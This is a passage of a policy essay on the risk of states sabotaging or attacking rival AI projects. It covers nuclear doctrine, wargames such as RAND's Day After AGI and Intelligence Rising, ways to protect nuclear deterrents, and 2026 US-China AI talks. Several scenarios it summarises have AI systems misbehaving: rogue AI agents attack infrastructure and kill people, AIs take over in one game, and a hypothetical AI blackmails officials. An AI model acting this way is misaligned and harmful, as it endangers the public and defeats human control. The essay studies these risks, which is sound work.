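Russia's nuclear doctrine allowed Moscow either to hold back or to escalate after Ukraine's drone attack on its bombers. The drones took off inside Russia, so they had not crossed the border in a mass attack, and Russia could still retaliate with missiles and submarines after losing some bombers. But the doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which Moscow could have cited to justify escalating.

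Some Russian experts had hoped that the new text would prevent such attacks. Dmitri Trenin argued that the West had lost much of its Cold War fear of nuclear weapons and that the changes would restore it. Vadim Kozyulin thought the doctrine left "absolutely no free rungs" on the escalation ladder, though he acknowledged that some earlier events could have served as a pretext for nuclear use under the new clause on mass air attacks. About six months later, Ukraine escalated further without triggering a nuclear response. An attack can therefore meet a published condition for nuclear use and still be unlikely to lead to it.

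These cases do not show that the chance of a nuclear reply was zero. If each of the three attacks had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of one, the chance of seeing no nuclear reply would still have been 73 per cent. Many governments would find a 10 per cent risk of nuclear attack intolerable. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had more reason than most to accept the risk.

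The cases also differ from a Chinese attack on American AI. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, while China could answer an American nuclear strike with one of its own. Washington would therefore have more to lose than Moscow did by carrying out its threat. But a government that believed damage to its radars was the start of a disarming strike might react very differently from Moscow, which had no reason to fear such a strike from Ukraine.

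American threats have been tested less often. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf damaged civilian infrastructure in partner countries, which the 2018 wording mentions, and brought no nuclear reply. The United States was already bombing Iran, so it had little need for another way to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, but a rival at peace with the United States has little reason to black out American cities and could expect severe conventional retaliation if it did.

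In March 2026, unidentified operators flew drones into the airspace of Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to three squadrons of B-52 bombers. The 2018 wording would clearly cover an attack on those bombers, but the United States could not have threatened anyone in particular until it knew who was flying the drones. A state whose AI project was covertly sabotaged would face the same problem.

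### Whether nuclear policy should name AI infrastructure

Naming AI infrastructure would warn a rival that bombing an American data centre is a serious act even if few people work there. The warning might matter most to a foreign planner who sees data centres as commercial property, or who has read proposals for mutual sabotage and concluded that Washington would accept some attacks as normal. Clear conditions for nuclear use can also reassure rivals. Krivolapov argues that Russia sets out its conditions in detail to tell rivals that it will not use nuclear weapons for other reasons, which makes them less likely to act in the mistaken belief that it is about to do so.

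The main argument against naming it is that few people would believe the threat. If China wrecked a training run and the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons, rivals might doubt American threats to retaliate for more serious attacks, such as those on warning satellites. If the United States instead felt bound to carry out the threat, it could start a nuclear war to protect its reputation.

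It would also lower the threshold for nuclear use, at least on paper, and other governments could copy the change. If China responded to American talk of strikes by declaring that it might answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons, the United States would have to take the threat into account. China would first have to abandon or reinterpret its no-first-use pledge, however.

A nuclear guarantee would also draw attention to targets. The government would have to decide which sites to cover, and whether to include those that combine frontier research with ordinary cloud services. A short list would reveal to a rival where the most valuable work takes place, while a long one would extend nuclear threats to buildings that mostly store personal and business files. Either list would help an enemy argue that data centres are military objects.

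Ambiguity avoids some of these problems. The 2018 review keeps "some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response, and Russia makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use a principle of its deterrence. Prokhor Tebin, another of the Russian experts, says this complicates an enemy's planning and gives Russia's leaders more freedom. A government that has not said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response also loses less if it is attacked and does not use nuclear weapons.

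A vague threat can deter an attacker even if the attacker thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose that stopping a rival's AI project is worth 10 to the attacker and that nuclear retaliation would do it 1,000 of harm on the same scale. A chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is then enough to deter it. But if the attacker expects the project to lead to its own disarmament and destruction, stopping the project might be worth 500, and the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 50 per cent. A nuclear threat that would deter a state that only wants to catch up in AI may therefore fail to deter one that fears for its survival.

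It seems better for the United States to stay ambiguous about nuclear use than to promise a nuclear response to attacks on data centres, because that promise would be hardest to believe in the cases most likely to arise. It could still remove one dangerous misunderstanding by stating that it would judge an attack on the power grid by the harm done, even if the attacker only meant to stop an AI project. It could also promise a conventional or cyber response to attacks on AI infrastructure, which a rival would find much easier to believe.

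## Exercises and games in which players face a rival close to AGI

Nuclear doctrine gives little idea of what officials would do if they learned that a rival was about to build AGI. Several groups have tried to find out by running games. RAND runs the largest series, Day After AGI, in which participants play the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president in a crisis.

By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That came to more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. A run lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, question an expert about it and work out their advice. An expert then briefs them on how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they advise again.

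*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. This scenario does not involve a rival's AI project.

### A Chinese crash programme

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, which comes closer to the fear behind preventive attack. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

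Many players wanted to help American developers go faster through capital investment and looser energy rules. They also suggested giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. Some options would have helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous. Players took these options more seriously if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. These players also wanted a more aggressive response, so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

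The players also disagreed about whether falling behind China was a worse danger than AI's threat to humanity. Those who thought it was wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

Burdette and Demelash had argued that leaders are more likely to attack if they expect the first state with AGI to keep its lead, and the players split over the same belief. This only modestly supports the theory, since a more aggressive response need not be an attack, and in the first turn China has only adopted an ambitious plan. The players also argued about how exactly American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. Much writing on preventive attack takes the answer for granted, but the players had to address the question because they were advising a president.

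The $200 billion has lost some of its power to shock. Amazon alone planned to spend a similar amount in 2026.

### Covert action and the wrong culprit

Cyber Surprise, a scenario RAND reported on in March 2026, deals more directly with sabotage. Its players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting the rival's model. A government might have to choose between the two, because disrupting one model can reveal the access the government would need to steal the next model.

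In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The players do not know who is responsible until a week later in game time, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in the spring of 2025.

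In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. It would have been hard to do all of these together. Fear of further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive and preventive measures.

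A government that blamed the wrong culprit in the first week could have mobilised against the country whose help it was about to need. This is a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can work without attribution. That may be true for the saboteur, but the victim will still look for a culprit, and its response may depend more on whom it suspects than on what the saboteur intended. The scenario is a severe test, though, because a ruined training run would probably provoke less anger than 26 deaths and a failing water supply.

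The players agreed on some precautions that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyber defences of military command systems and isolating data centres that hackers might have compromised.

Nobody plays China in these exercises, so no opponent responds to the players' advice. RAND designed Breakwater, a two-player game from April 2026, to study preventive attack. Because it has a second player, it can test a central claim of MAIM, that a state threatened with sabotage will back down. In a mathematical game such as Root's, the payoffs determine the best choice, but human players can also misread each other.

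### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is older than the RAND series and gives China its own team. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play, and its designers gave it fixed rules in 2019. Teams representing governments and technology companies compete to develop "radically transformative AI". A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

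Players often stole a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training secrets, and such theft was one of the most common events. They also hacked widely, especially to spy. Before the final stage, they used military force mostly over Taiwan. The resulting damage to chip supplies slowed AI but didn't stop it, which roughly matches the results of the simulation of attacks on computing power.

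In the final stage, American companies generally sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races frequently ended with the losing bloc using force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, while Axios says only that governments sometimes do this. Often there was no clear loser, because several teams reached transformative AI at the same time.

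Players who attacked at this stage did so long after the best time to hit chip production. But to attack earlier, they would have had to start a war over a forecast rather than a danger that every player could see. Real leaders might also be tempted to wait too long.

The players seem to have feared domination in general more than nuclear disarmament in particular. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome usually required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. They even became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if such an agreement was in place. But agreements were hard to reach, and players often cheated on them.

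An outside expert obtained these findings by questioning the three senior facilitators, not by counting moves in each game. Games that end in war are easier to remember than uneventful ones, which may have skewed the facilitators' answers. They also say that running the game has made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, but they were reacting to a world they had designed themselves.

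The game was still being played in 2025, when *Beyond human control* (2025) described a session set in 2026 with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, even though the Americans had not attacked anything.

### The AI 2027 scenario

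*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a race to superintelligence, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published it in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2, which helps DeepCent, the leading Chinese company.

The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has hardened its main site. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan. By mid-2027 OpenBrain has automated most of its research, making its progress ten times as fast. American defence officials start asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and they consider physical attacks on Chinese data centres. In this scenario, the United States moves up the sabotage ladder in roughly the order that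 MAIM predicts, although it is the country ahead in AI.

In December 2026 the technical part of the story looks much less far-fetched than it did to many readers in 2025. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and China lags by about as much as it does in the story. The politics have so far been calmer than in the story. In May the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI. Stokes raised the idea of bombing data centres in a study for CNAS (2026), a year before the fictional officials do, but neither government is known to have adopted it.

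Critics in *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* and the discussion beneath it think the scenario neglects Taiwan. They argue that China could already occupy the island, though with heavy losses, and would do so if its government's legitimacy were at stake. One commenter adds that the loss of Taiwan's chips could leave the two countries with about the same computing power, so neither would have a lead that gave it time for safety work. The commenter also wants Kokotajlo's team to publish the rules of its exercise. That would help outsiders judge how much of the story came from the players and how much from the designers.

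In one of the team's later games, conventional missiles hit data centres and destroyed much of the world's computing power, but the AIs still took over. China's leaders in that game were competent and alarmed, and they considered both American dominance and the risk of human extinction unacceptable. However, play began only about nine months before superintelligence, and China had less computing power and international influence than the United States. It had almost nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unworried. The missile strikes made Taiwan more valuable, because each month's new chips were now a larger share of the world's total.

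In a companion game, the American president was the one who wanted a pause. China readily agreed, and the humans won. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a worried state is much more likely to get a pause if it is also in the lead, which China and Russia are not.

### Theft, cyberattack, force and negotiation compared

The exercises differ too much for anyone to add up their results, but they allow a rough comparison.

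| Choice | How common | When players favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, and reportedly popular in Cyber Surprise | Throughout the race |
| Cyberattack | Widespread in Intelligence Rising, though mainly for spying. Players in Cyber Surprise reportedly favoured disruption too | While the race was still open |
| Physical force | A recurring end to races in Intelligence Rising, and missile strikes in one of the AI 2027 team's later games | In disputes over Taiwan, or when a rival was about to win |
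| Negotiation | A recurring but fragile outcome in Intelligence Rising, and the choice of some players in Two Moonshots | When they feared AI itself more than they feared the rival |

Players thus tended to start with milder forms of sabotage, which fits the forecast behind MAIM. There is much less evidence for the next step, in which sabotage or the threat of it persuades the front-runner to stop. In Intelligence Rising, agreements usually came about when governments imposed them on companies, and even then the parties had trouble trusting one another.

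Fear for the nuclear deterrent does not stand out as a motive in any of these games. This may be because of how the games were set up rather than because the fear is weak. RAND's players represent the United States, which has a large and well-protected arsenal, and their scenarios do not begin with a report that someone can now find American submarines. To test the fear, a game would have to give a team a small arsenal and growing doubts about whether that arsenal would survive.

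### What the players cannot reveal

The most useful results are the questions players could not answer. In Two Moonshots, they could not tell whether China could reach AGI in 12 months or whether the American company had actually reached it, and they disagreed about how much time they had because they meant different things by "AGI". A government could work on these questions now, which is the purpose of the exercises. Girven calls the aim "not prediction but preparedness".

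The games are a poor source of probabilities. In Intelligence Rising, a moderator decides how much a chip embargo raises the odds of an invasion, so a tally of invasions would partly measure what moderators believe. Each scenario has also been run only a few times. If 30 per cent of real cabinets would order a strike in some situation, and six groups of players behaved like randomly chosen cabinets, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that none of the six ordered one.

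The players are also an imperfect sample. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 were current or former American officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, and also sought out people interested in the subject. Such players probably take AGI more seriously than a real cabinet would, and they have an expert in the room to brief them on the crisis. The exercises therefore skip the stage at which critics of MAIM expect leaders to make mistakes, when the warning is still one disputed report among many.

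Games also cannot reproduce the fear of people who would live with the result. Players may be too willing to attack a nuclear power because they will not lose a city in retaliation. They also do not risk losing their country by waiting, so they lack the desperation that led Japan to war in 1941 and may be too willing to wait. The games provide no way to tell which error is larger.

No serving Chinese or Russian official is known to have played in any of the games described here, though they are the players who matter most for this subject. Outside the United States, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used RAND's method with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a scenario where criminals misused an AI model. In Canada, a think tank and the government's Privy Council Office held a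 full-day exercise in the spring of 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

China appears as a team in some of these games. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found the China team more consistent and rational than the US team in reducing risk, but this describes how the players imagined China. They also noticed that American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which casts doubt on how well any player can portray the Politburo. Russia, which has a large arsenal and a weak AI industry, is not one of the states in Intelligence Rising, so the game cannot test the case in which Hendrycks and Khoja most fear open war.

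Chinese readers may not see the full scenarios. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many reports from the first days after publication left out China, DeepCent and the race between the United States and China.

In a CSIS exercise in July 2026, American lawmakers played the United States, and a trained AI agent, rather than a person, played China. CSIS was impressed enough to suggest building similar agents for Russia, Iran and North Korea. An agent can respond quickly and play the same crisis hundreds of times. But if this one was trained on what Chinese strategists publish, that material would have included a great deal about drones and submarines and almost nothing about AGI.

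## Retaliation forces that cannot be disarmed, and other alternatives to attack

A state that fears an AI project threatens its nuclear deterrent can protect the deterrent instead of attacking the project. Protection gives nobody a reason to retaliate, and it also helps against laboratories that the state's spies have missed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani explains that nuclear forces must survive an attack and endure through a crisis. The state therefore has to protect its weapons and also the people and systems that give the orders.

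| Means of protection | AI threat it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More silos and warheads | More accurate attacks, better missile defence | Cost, and rivals may build more too |
| Mobile launchers | Finding weapons | Fails if satellites can watch continuously |
| Submarines | Finding weapons on land | Losing one boat loses many warheads |
| Decoys and random movement | Finding weapons | A spy can reveal which are real |
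| Isolated command networks | Hacking command systems | People still carry data in and out |
| Launch on warning | Destroying silos and command posts | False alarms |
| Delegated authority | Killing leaders | Rogue or mistaken launch |
| Semi-automatic retaliation | Killing leaders, cutting communications | Machine error |
| Torpedoes, cruise missiles, hidden devices | Intercepting missiles | Accidents and broken treaties |

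### Making weapons harder to find

Silos are the simplest case because an attacker already knows where they are, so better sensors add little. The attacker might use two warheads on each silo to be fairly sure of destroying it, so every new silo uses up part of the attacker's arsenal.

Mobile launchers rely for protection on the attacker's information about their location being out of date. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a truck carrying a launcher at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by then. AI threatens this protection if it can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow the truck and redirect the missile.

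Moving launchers at random makes their movements impossible to predict, though an attacker may still observe them. Fearon points out in Kreps and colleagues that if a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. Decoys make the real launchers harder to identify. Suppose a state has 20 real launchers and 80 identical-looking decoys, and an attacker can destroy 90 of the 100. The attacker would have less than a 10 per cent chance of destroying all the real ones, and on average two would survive. Without the decoys, it would easily destroy all 20.

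Fearon relies on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its software. It adds that a defender can always make the problem harder with more decoys. This is a strong argument against expecting a perfect disarming strike, but an attacker might settle for finding most of the launchers and rely on missile defences to stop missiles fired from the rest.

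Submarines are harder to track than trucks, until underwater drones and sensors improve. Fearon relays the political scientist Andrew Lim's suggestion that, in a world of "transparent oceans", the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. The idea suits Russia better than China, because Baikal is the deepest lake in the world and Qinghai Lake is only about 30 metres deep, which leaves a large submarine little room to hide.

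### Keeping command working under attack

An attacker could also stop launch orders from reaching the weapons. Fearon notes that disabling command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The defender therefore needs only enough backup links to restore contact in time, not perfect security.

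The usual remedy for hacking is an air gap, which means keeping command computers off all outside networks. Parts of the system must still receive radio signals, which Fearon suggests protecting with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. He adds that crews could program a missile's target before launch, so it needed no further contact, though he admits this would be dangerous. Air gaps can fail, as when Stuxnet reached the isolated computers at Natanz, probably on portable drives. Fearon has no remedy for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, although he doubts nuclear weapons would be the main worry in such a world.

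If an enemy might kill the leadership, a government can authorise other people to retaliate. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A North Korean law of 2022 orders an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the order.

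Under launch on warning, a country would fire its missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them or the means of ordering their use. Leaders would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, and less if the attack came from a nearby submarine.

### The Soviet Perimeter system and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union brought in a semi-automatic system called Perimeter in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), it worked roughly as follows:

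1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission to retaliate in advance.
2. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by looking for flashes, radiation, shock waves and tremors.
3. Officers in a deep bunker check whether they can still reach the leadership.
4. If the system is on, warheads have exploded and the leadership is silent, the officers launch special command rockets.
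5. The rockets fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter that needed no officers but decided against it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still operational.

A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died. This could make a hasty launch less likely. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it did nothing to discourage an American attack at the time.

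Perimeter is only partly suited to the AI threat. If a rival disarmed Russia with conventional missiles and hacking alone, Perimeter's sensors would have no nuclear explosions to detect. Russia could change the rules so that the loss of communications alone triggered the system, but then a cyberattack or a technical failure could set off a nuclear war.

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a president too little time to recognise an attack and order a reply. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces, following responses decided in advance. In Perimeter, by contrast, officers launch the command rockets.

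One critic, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the following month that he strongly favoured military AI but opposed its use in nuclear command. Luke O'Brien replied on War on the Rocks that the United States should not build a dead hand. The critics have the better case where the United States is concerned, because its submarines can retaliate after an attack, so the president does not need to decide within minutes. The argument for a dead hand is somewhat stronger for a state with few submarines and a vulnerable capital, which is also the kind of state that would most fear a rival's AI.

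How often such a system is switched on matters as much as how reliable it is. Suppose it has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each day it is on. If it is always on, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in ten years is about 31 per cent. If leaders switch it on for only ten days in that time, the chance is 0.1 per cent. But fear of a sudden AI-enabled strike would push leaders towards leaving it on.

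### Weapons that avoid missile defences

Russia's response to American missile defence includes two weapons that a shield against ballistic missiles would not stop. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself across an ocean towards a coast. Fearon mentions that such torpedoes could be hidden on the seabed in advance. Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small reactor, which should allow it to fly for many hours and approach from an unexpected direction.

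In October 2025 Russia said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours and that Poseidon had run on its own reactor. Both weapons are slow, so they would be poor at a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles but could still be useful for retaliation. They can also be dangerous to their owner. An explosion at a Russian test site in August 2019 killed at least five nuclear specialists, and American officials linked the accident to Burevestnik.

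Fearon lists several stranger possibilities:

- Hypersonic gliders or weapons in partial orbit could change course at random, and large numbers of them mixed with decoys could overwhelm the defender's computers.
- Cargo ships could release underwater drones near an enemy's ports.
- Agents could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities and leave them hidden there, perhaps by using the routes of drug smugglers.
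- A state could hide weapons in the oceans or in distant orbits.

Fearon does not recommend these options, and warns that an arms race to restore the deterrent could also be dangerous. Treaties from 1967 and 1971 ban nuclear weapons in orbit and on most of the seabed. Hidden devices would be worse. They deter only an enemy that knows they exist, and that enemy would search for them frantically. If it found one, it could easily conclude that an attack was about to begin.

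### China's build-up as evidence

China's nuclear build-up is the best current evidence of what a state does when it worries about being disarmed. SIPRI estimated that China had 320 warheads at the start of 2020 and 600 at the start of 2025. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it had 620 at the start of 2026. China has also built about 350 new silos for long-range missiles.

An attacker that used two warheads on each of 350 Chinese silos would need 700, or about 42 per cent of the 1,670 strategic warheads the United States has deployed. It would have to hit every silo unless it knew which were empty. The silos, together with early warning, also make it easier for China to launch before an attack arrives.

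AGI was probably not the reason for the build-up, because researchers spotted the new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. The case shows Beijing responding to a general fear of American technology by spending heavily on its own forces over several years rather than by sabotaging the technology.

China's nuclear expansion could have other explanations. A larger arsenal might discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, or allow China to threaten limited nuclear use in a regional war. Tong Zhao's study for the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics. He argues that Chinese leaders see a large arsenal as a source of national power that will make the United States accept China's rise, though they have not worked out exactly how. The military services and the weapons industry also gain from expansion, whatever its purpose.

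These motives are hard to separate, because a missile that can survive an attack can also support a threat over Taiwan. But a state that wanted only a secure second strike could stop building once enough warheads were likely to survive, while one that wanted equal status might continue until it matched the United States. The estimates suggest that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, and it would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. The slowdown may be temporary, or an error in the estimates, so it is weak evidence that China is satisfied with the size of its arsenal.

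### Speed, false alarms and the fear of domination

China loaded more than 100 missiles into its silo fields within four or five years of starting to build them, and Pimpale estimates that the leader in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. If both figures are roughly right, a state that waited to build silos until its rival's AI was clearly superior could finish too late, but one that started a few years earlier would probably be safe.

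The defender also has an advantage because decoys and random patrols take much less time to arrange than new missiles take to build. Fearon points out that even a brilliant AI design has to go through engineering, manufacturing and training before it becomes a weapon. Those delays apply less to hacking, since an AI might find a way into a command system within days. Protecting networks is therefore probably most urgent, and a government can also improve them faster than it can build submarines.

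The main danger is that a frightened state will choose the quickest remedies, which tend to be the most prone to accidents. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

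A system that fired on satellite warning alone could have started a nuclear war on the night Petrov saw a false warning of five missiles. Perimeter would not have fired, even if it had already been in service, because no warhead had exploded. AI might help officers check one sensor against another, but a rival might also use AI to fake a more convincing attack than the one Petrov saw.

Suppose a state thinks it faces a 0.5 per cent chance of a disarming strike each year, and that launch on warning would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Launch on warning would then make nuclear war less likely only if it added less than a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of an accidental launch. Mobile launchers and decoys could also reduce the danger of a disarming strike, with little added risk of accidental launch, so a state with time to choose should prefer them.

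These measures do little for a state that mainly fears wider domination. To guard against that, it would need a share of the technology, an agreement about its use, or a competitive AI industry of its own.

### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

The state that leads in AI can also act to make an attack less likely. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller divides its options into three approaches.

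Under the approach he calls "protect and preempt", the leader tries to convince a rival that an attack would fail. The leader can hide, harden or duplicate its AI facilities and defend them against missiles and hackers. It can also strike first at the rival's means of attack, although this could start the war it was trying to avoid. Protection has to be paid for in advance and may slow AI research. A partial defence may achieve little, because the rival can attack whichever weak point remains. Even an attack with almost no chance of success can be tempting if the attacker would lose almost nothing by trying, as might be the case with a cyberattack.

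"Threaten and respond" relies on punishment. Mueller thinks a threat to damage the attacker's AI industry in return would probably be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might happily accept the exchange. Larger threats are harder to believe. Mueller notes that a state could make escalation look more likely by placing its AI facilities near civilians. The MAIM proposal recommends placing them far from civilians to save lives, but this may also make attacking them less risky for the attacker.

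"Reassure and reward" is meant to make peace more attractive to the rival. The leader could exchange technology, open its projects to inspection, or bring in allies who might restrain it. It could even deliberately leave its AI industry vulnerable, but Mueller thinks this would be difficult for the United States, whose industry is large, privately owned and full of duplicate facilities. He also warns that reputations change slowly, and that a suspicious rival will pay more attention to actions than to words.

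A government can only partly combine the three approaches. It cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure China. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility while improving its ability to attack. Mueller favours measures that conflict least with the others, such as backup facilities that threaten nobody and better ways to identify who carried out an attack.

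In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose another form of reassurance, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through distinct hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. They think ordinary arms control would fail for AI because civilian and military systems look so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. This could reassure a rival that feared military uses of commercial AI, but it would do less about a civilian research model that could quickly design weapons.

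### AGI Rideout and a pledge not to attack

Frelinger and Mueller proposed the AGI Rideout strategy in April 2026. It relies mainly on protection, through a more resilient AI industry and countermeasures to a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Its inspiration is the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller do not want to limit the pace of AI development, and they aim to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

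An anonymous blog post, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), says that the full plan is unlikely to be cheap because it is so broad, including a new agency to respond to AI threats and an intelligence centre to watch for them. It also points out that Frelinger and Mueller do not trust states to recognise approaching AGI, yet expect the new centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. This second criticism is fair, but it does not rule out the plan, because testing a new submarine-hunting drone leaves more traces than training a model does. However, if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the countermeasures might always arrive too late.

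Michael Mazarr combines resilience with a promise in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and both show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI, and on accidents and misuse.
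- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It protects its AI industry and prepares society as a whole for attacks and accidents, while keeping the ability to retaliate.

Mazarr admits that the promise alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate incidents, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, which destroying a rival's data centres would not prevent.

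AI's rapid progress during 2026 makes it less safe to assume a slow transition, although new discoveries still need testing and factories. A mutual promise not to sabotage rival projects is also weakest when it matters most, because a state that came to believe its survival was at stake could break it. Before then, the promise might still be useful. Each government would be a little less likely to blame an unexplained laboratory failure on the other, and would find it harder to prepare openly for an attack.

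A rival may see resilience as a threat, though. According to the critique of AGI Rideout, Beijing could interpret hardened data centres as preparation for a breakout, in which the United States pulls ahead and no one can stop it. China would also have a reason to act sooner if it thought it could stop an American project now but not once the new defences were finished. The same reasoning led Israel to bomb Osirak when it did.

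The seriousness of this objection depends on what the rival fears. China can tolerate American data centres that it cannot sabotage if its nuclear forces are secure, but it would be alarmed to lose that option if it expected American AI to disarm it. The United States could reduce the danger by starting with backups and cybersecurity, which draw less attention than underground data centres, and by limiting the missile defences and tracking systems that directly threaten China's deterrent. China's efforts to protect its missiles would also help, though Washington tends to treat those efforts as a threat.

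### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

CNAS reports that Trump and Xi told their representatives in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes talks between the two sides shortly before a summit in Washington that September. At the summit, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. But the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term AI.

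The incident channel could help in the situation that worries Mueller, where a laboratory is damaged and nobody knows who did it. A government could ask its rival about the damage, or warn it that a dangerous model had escaped. The call would give both leaders an alternative to guessing, though it would not prove that the rival was telling the truth. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also hoped to exchange methods for testing large models, according to Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026).

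The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced less than this. Trump said he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip sales to China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders differed on international rules.

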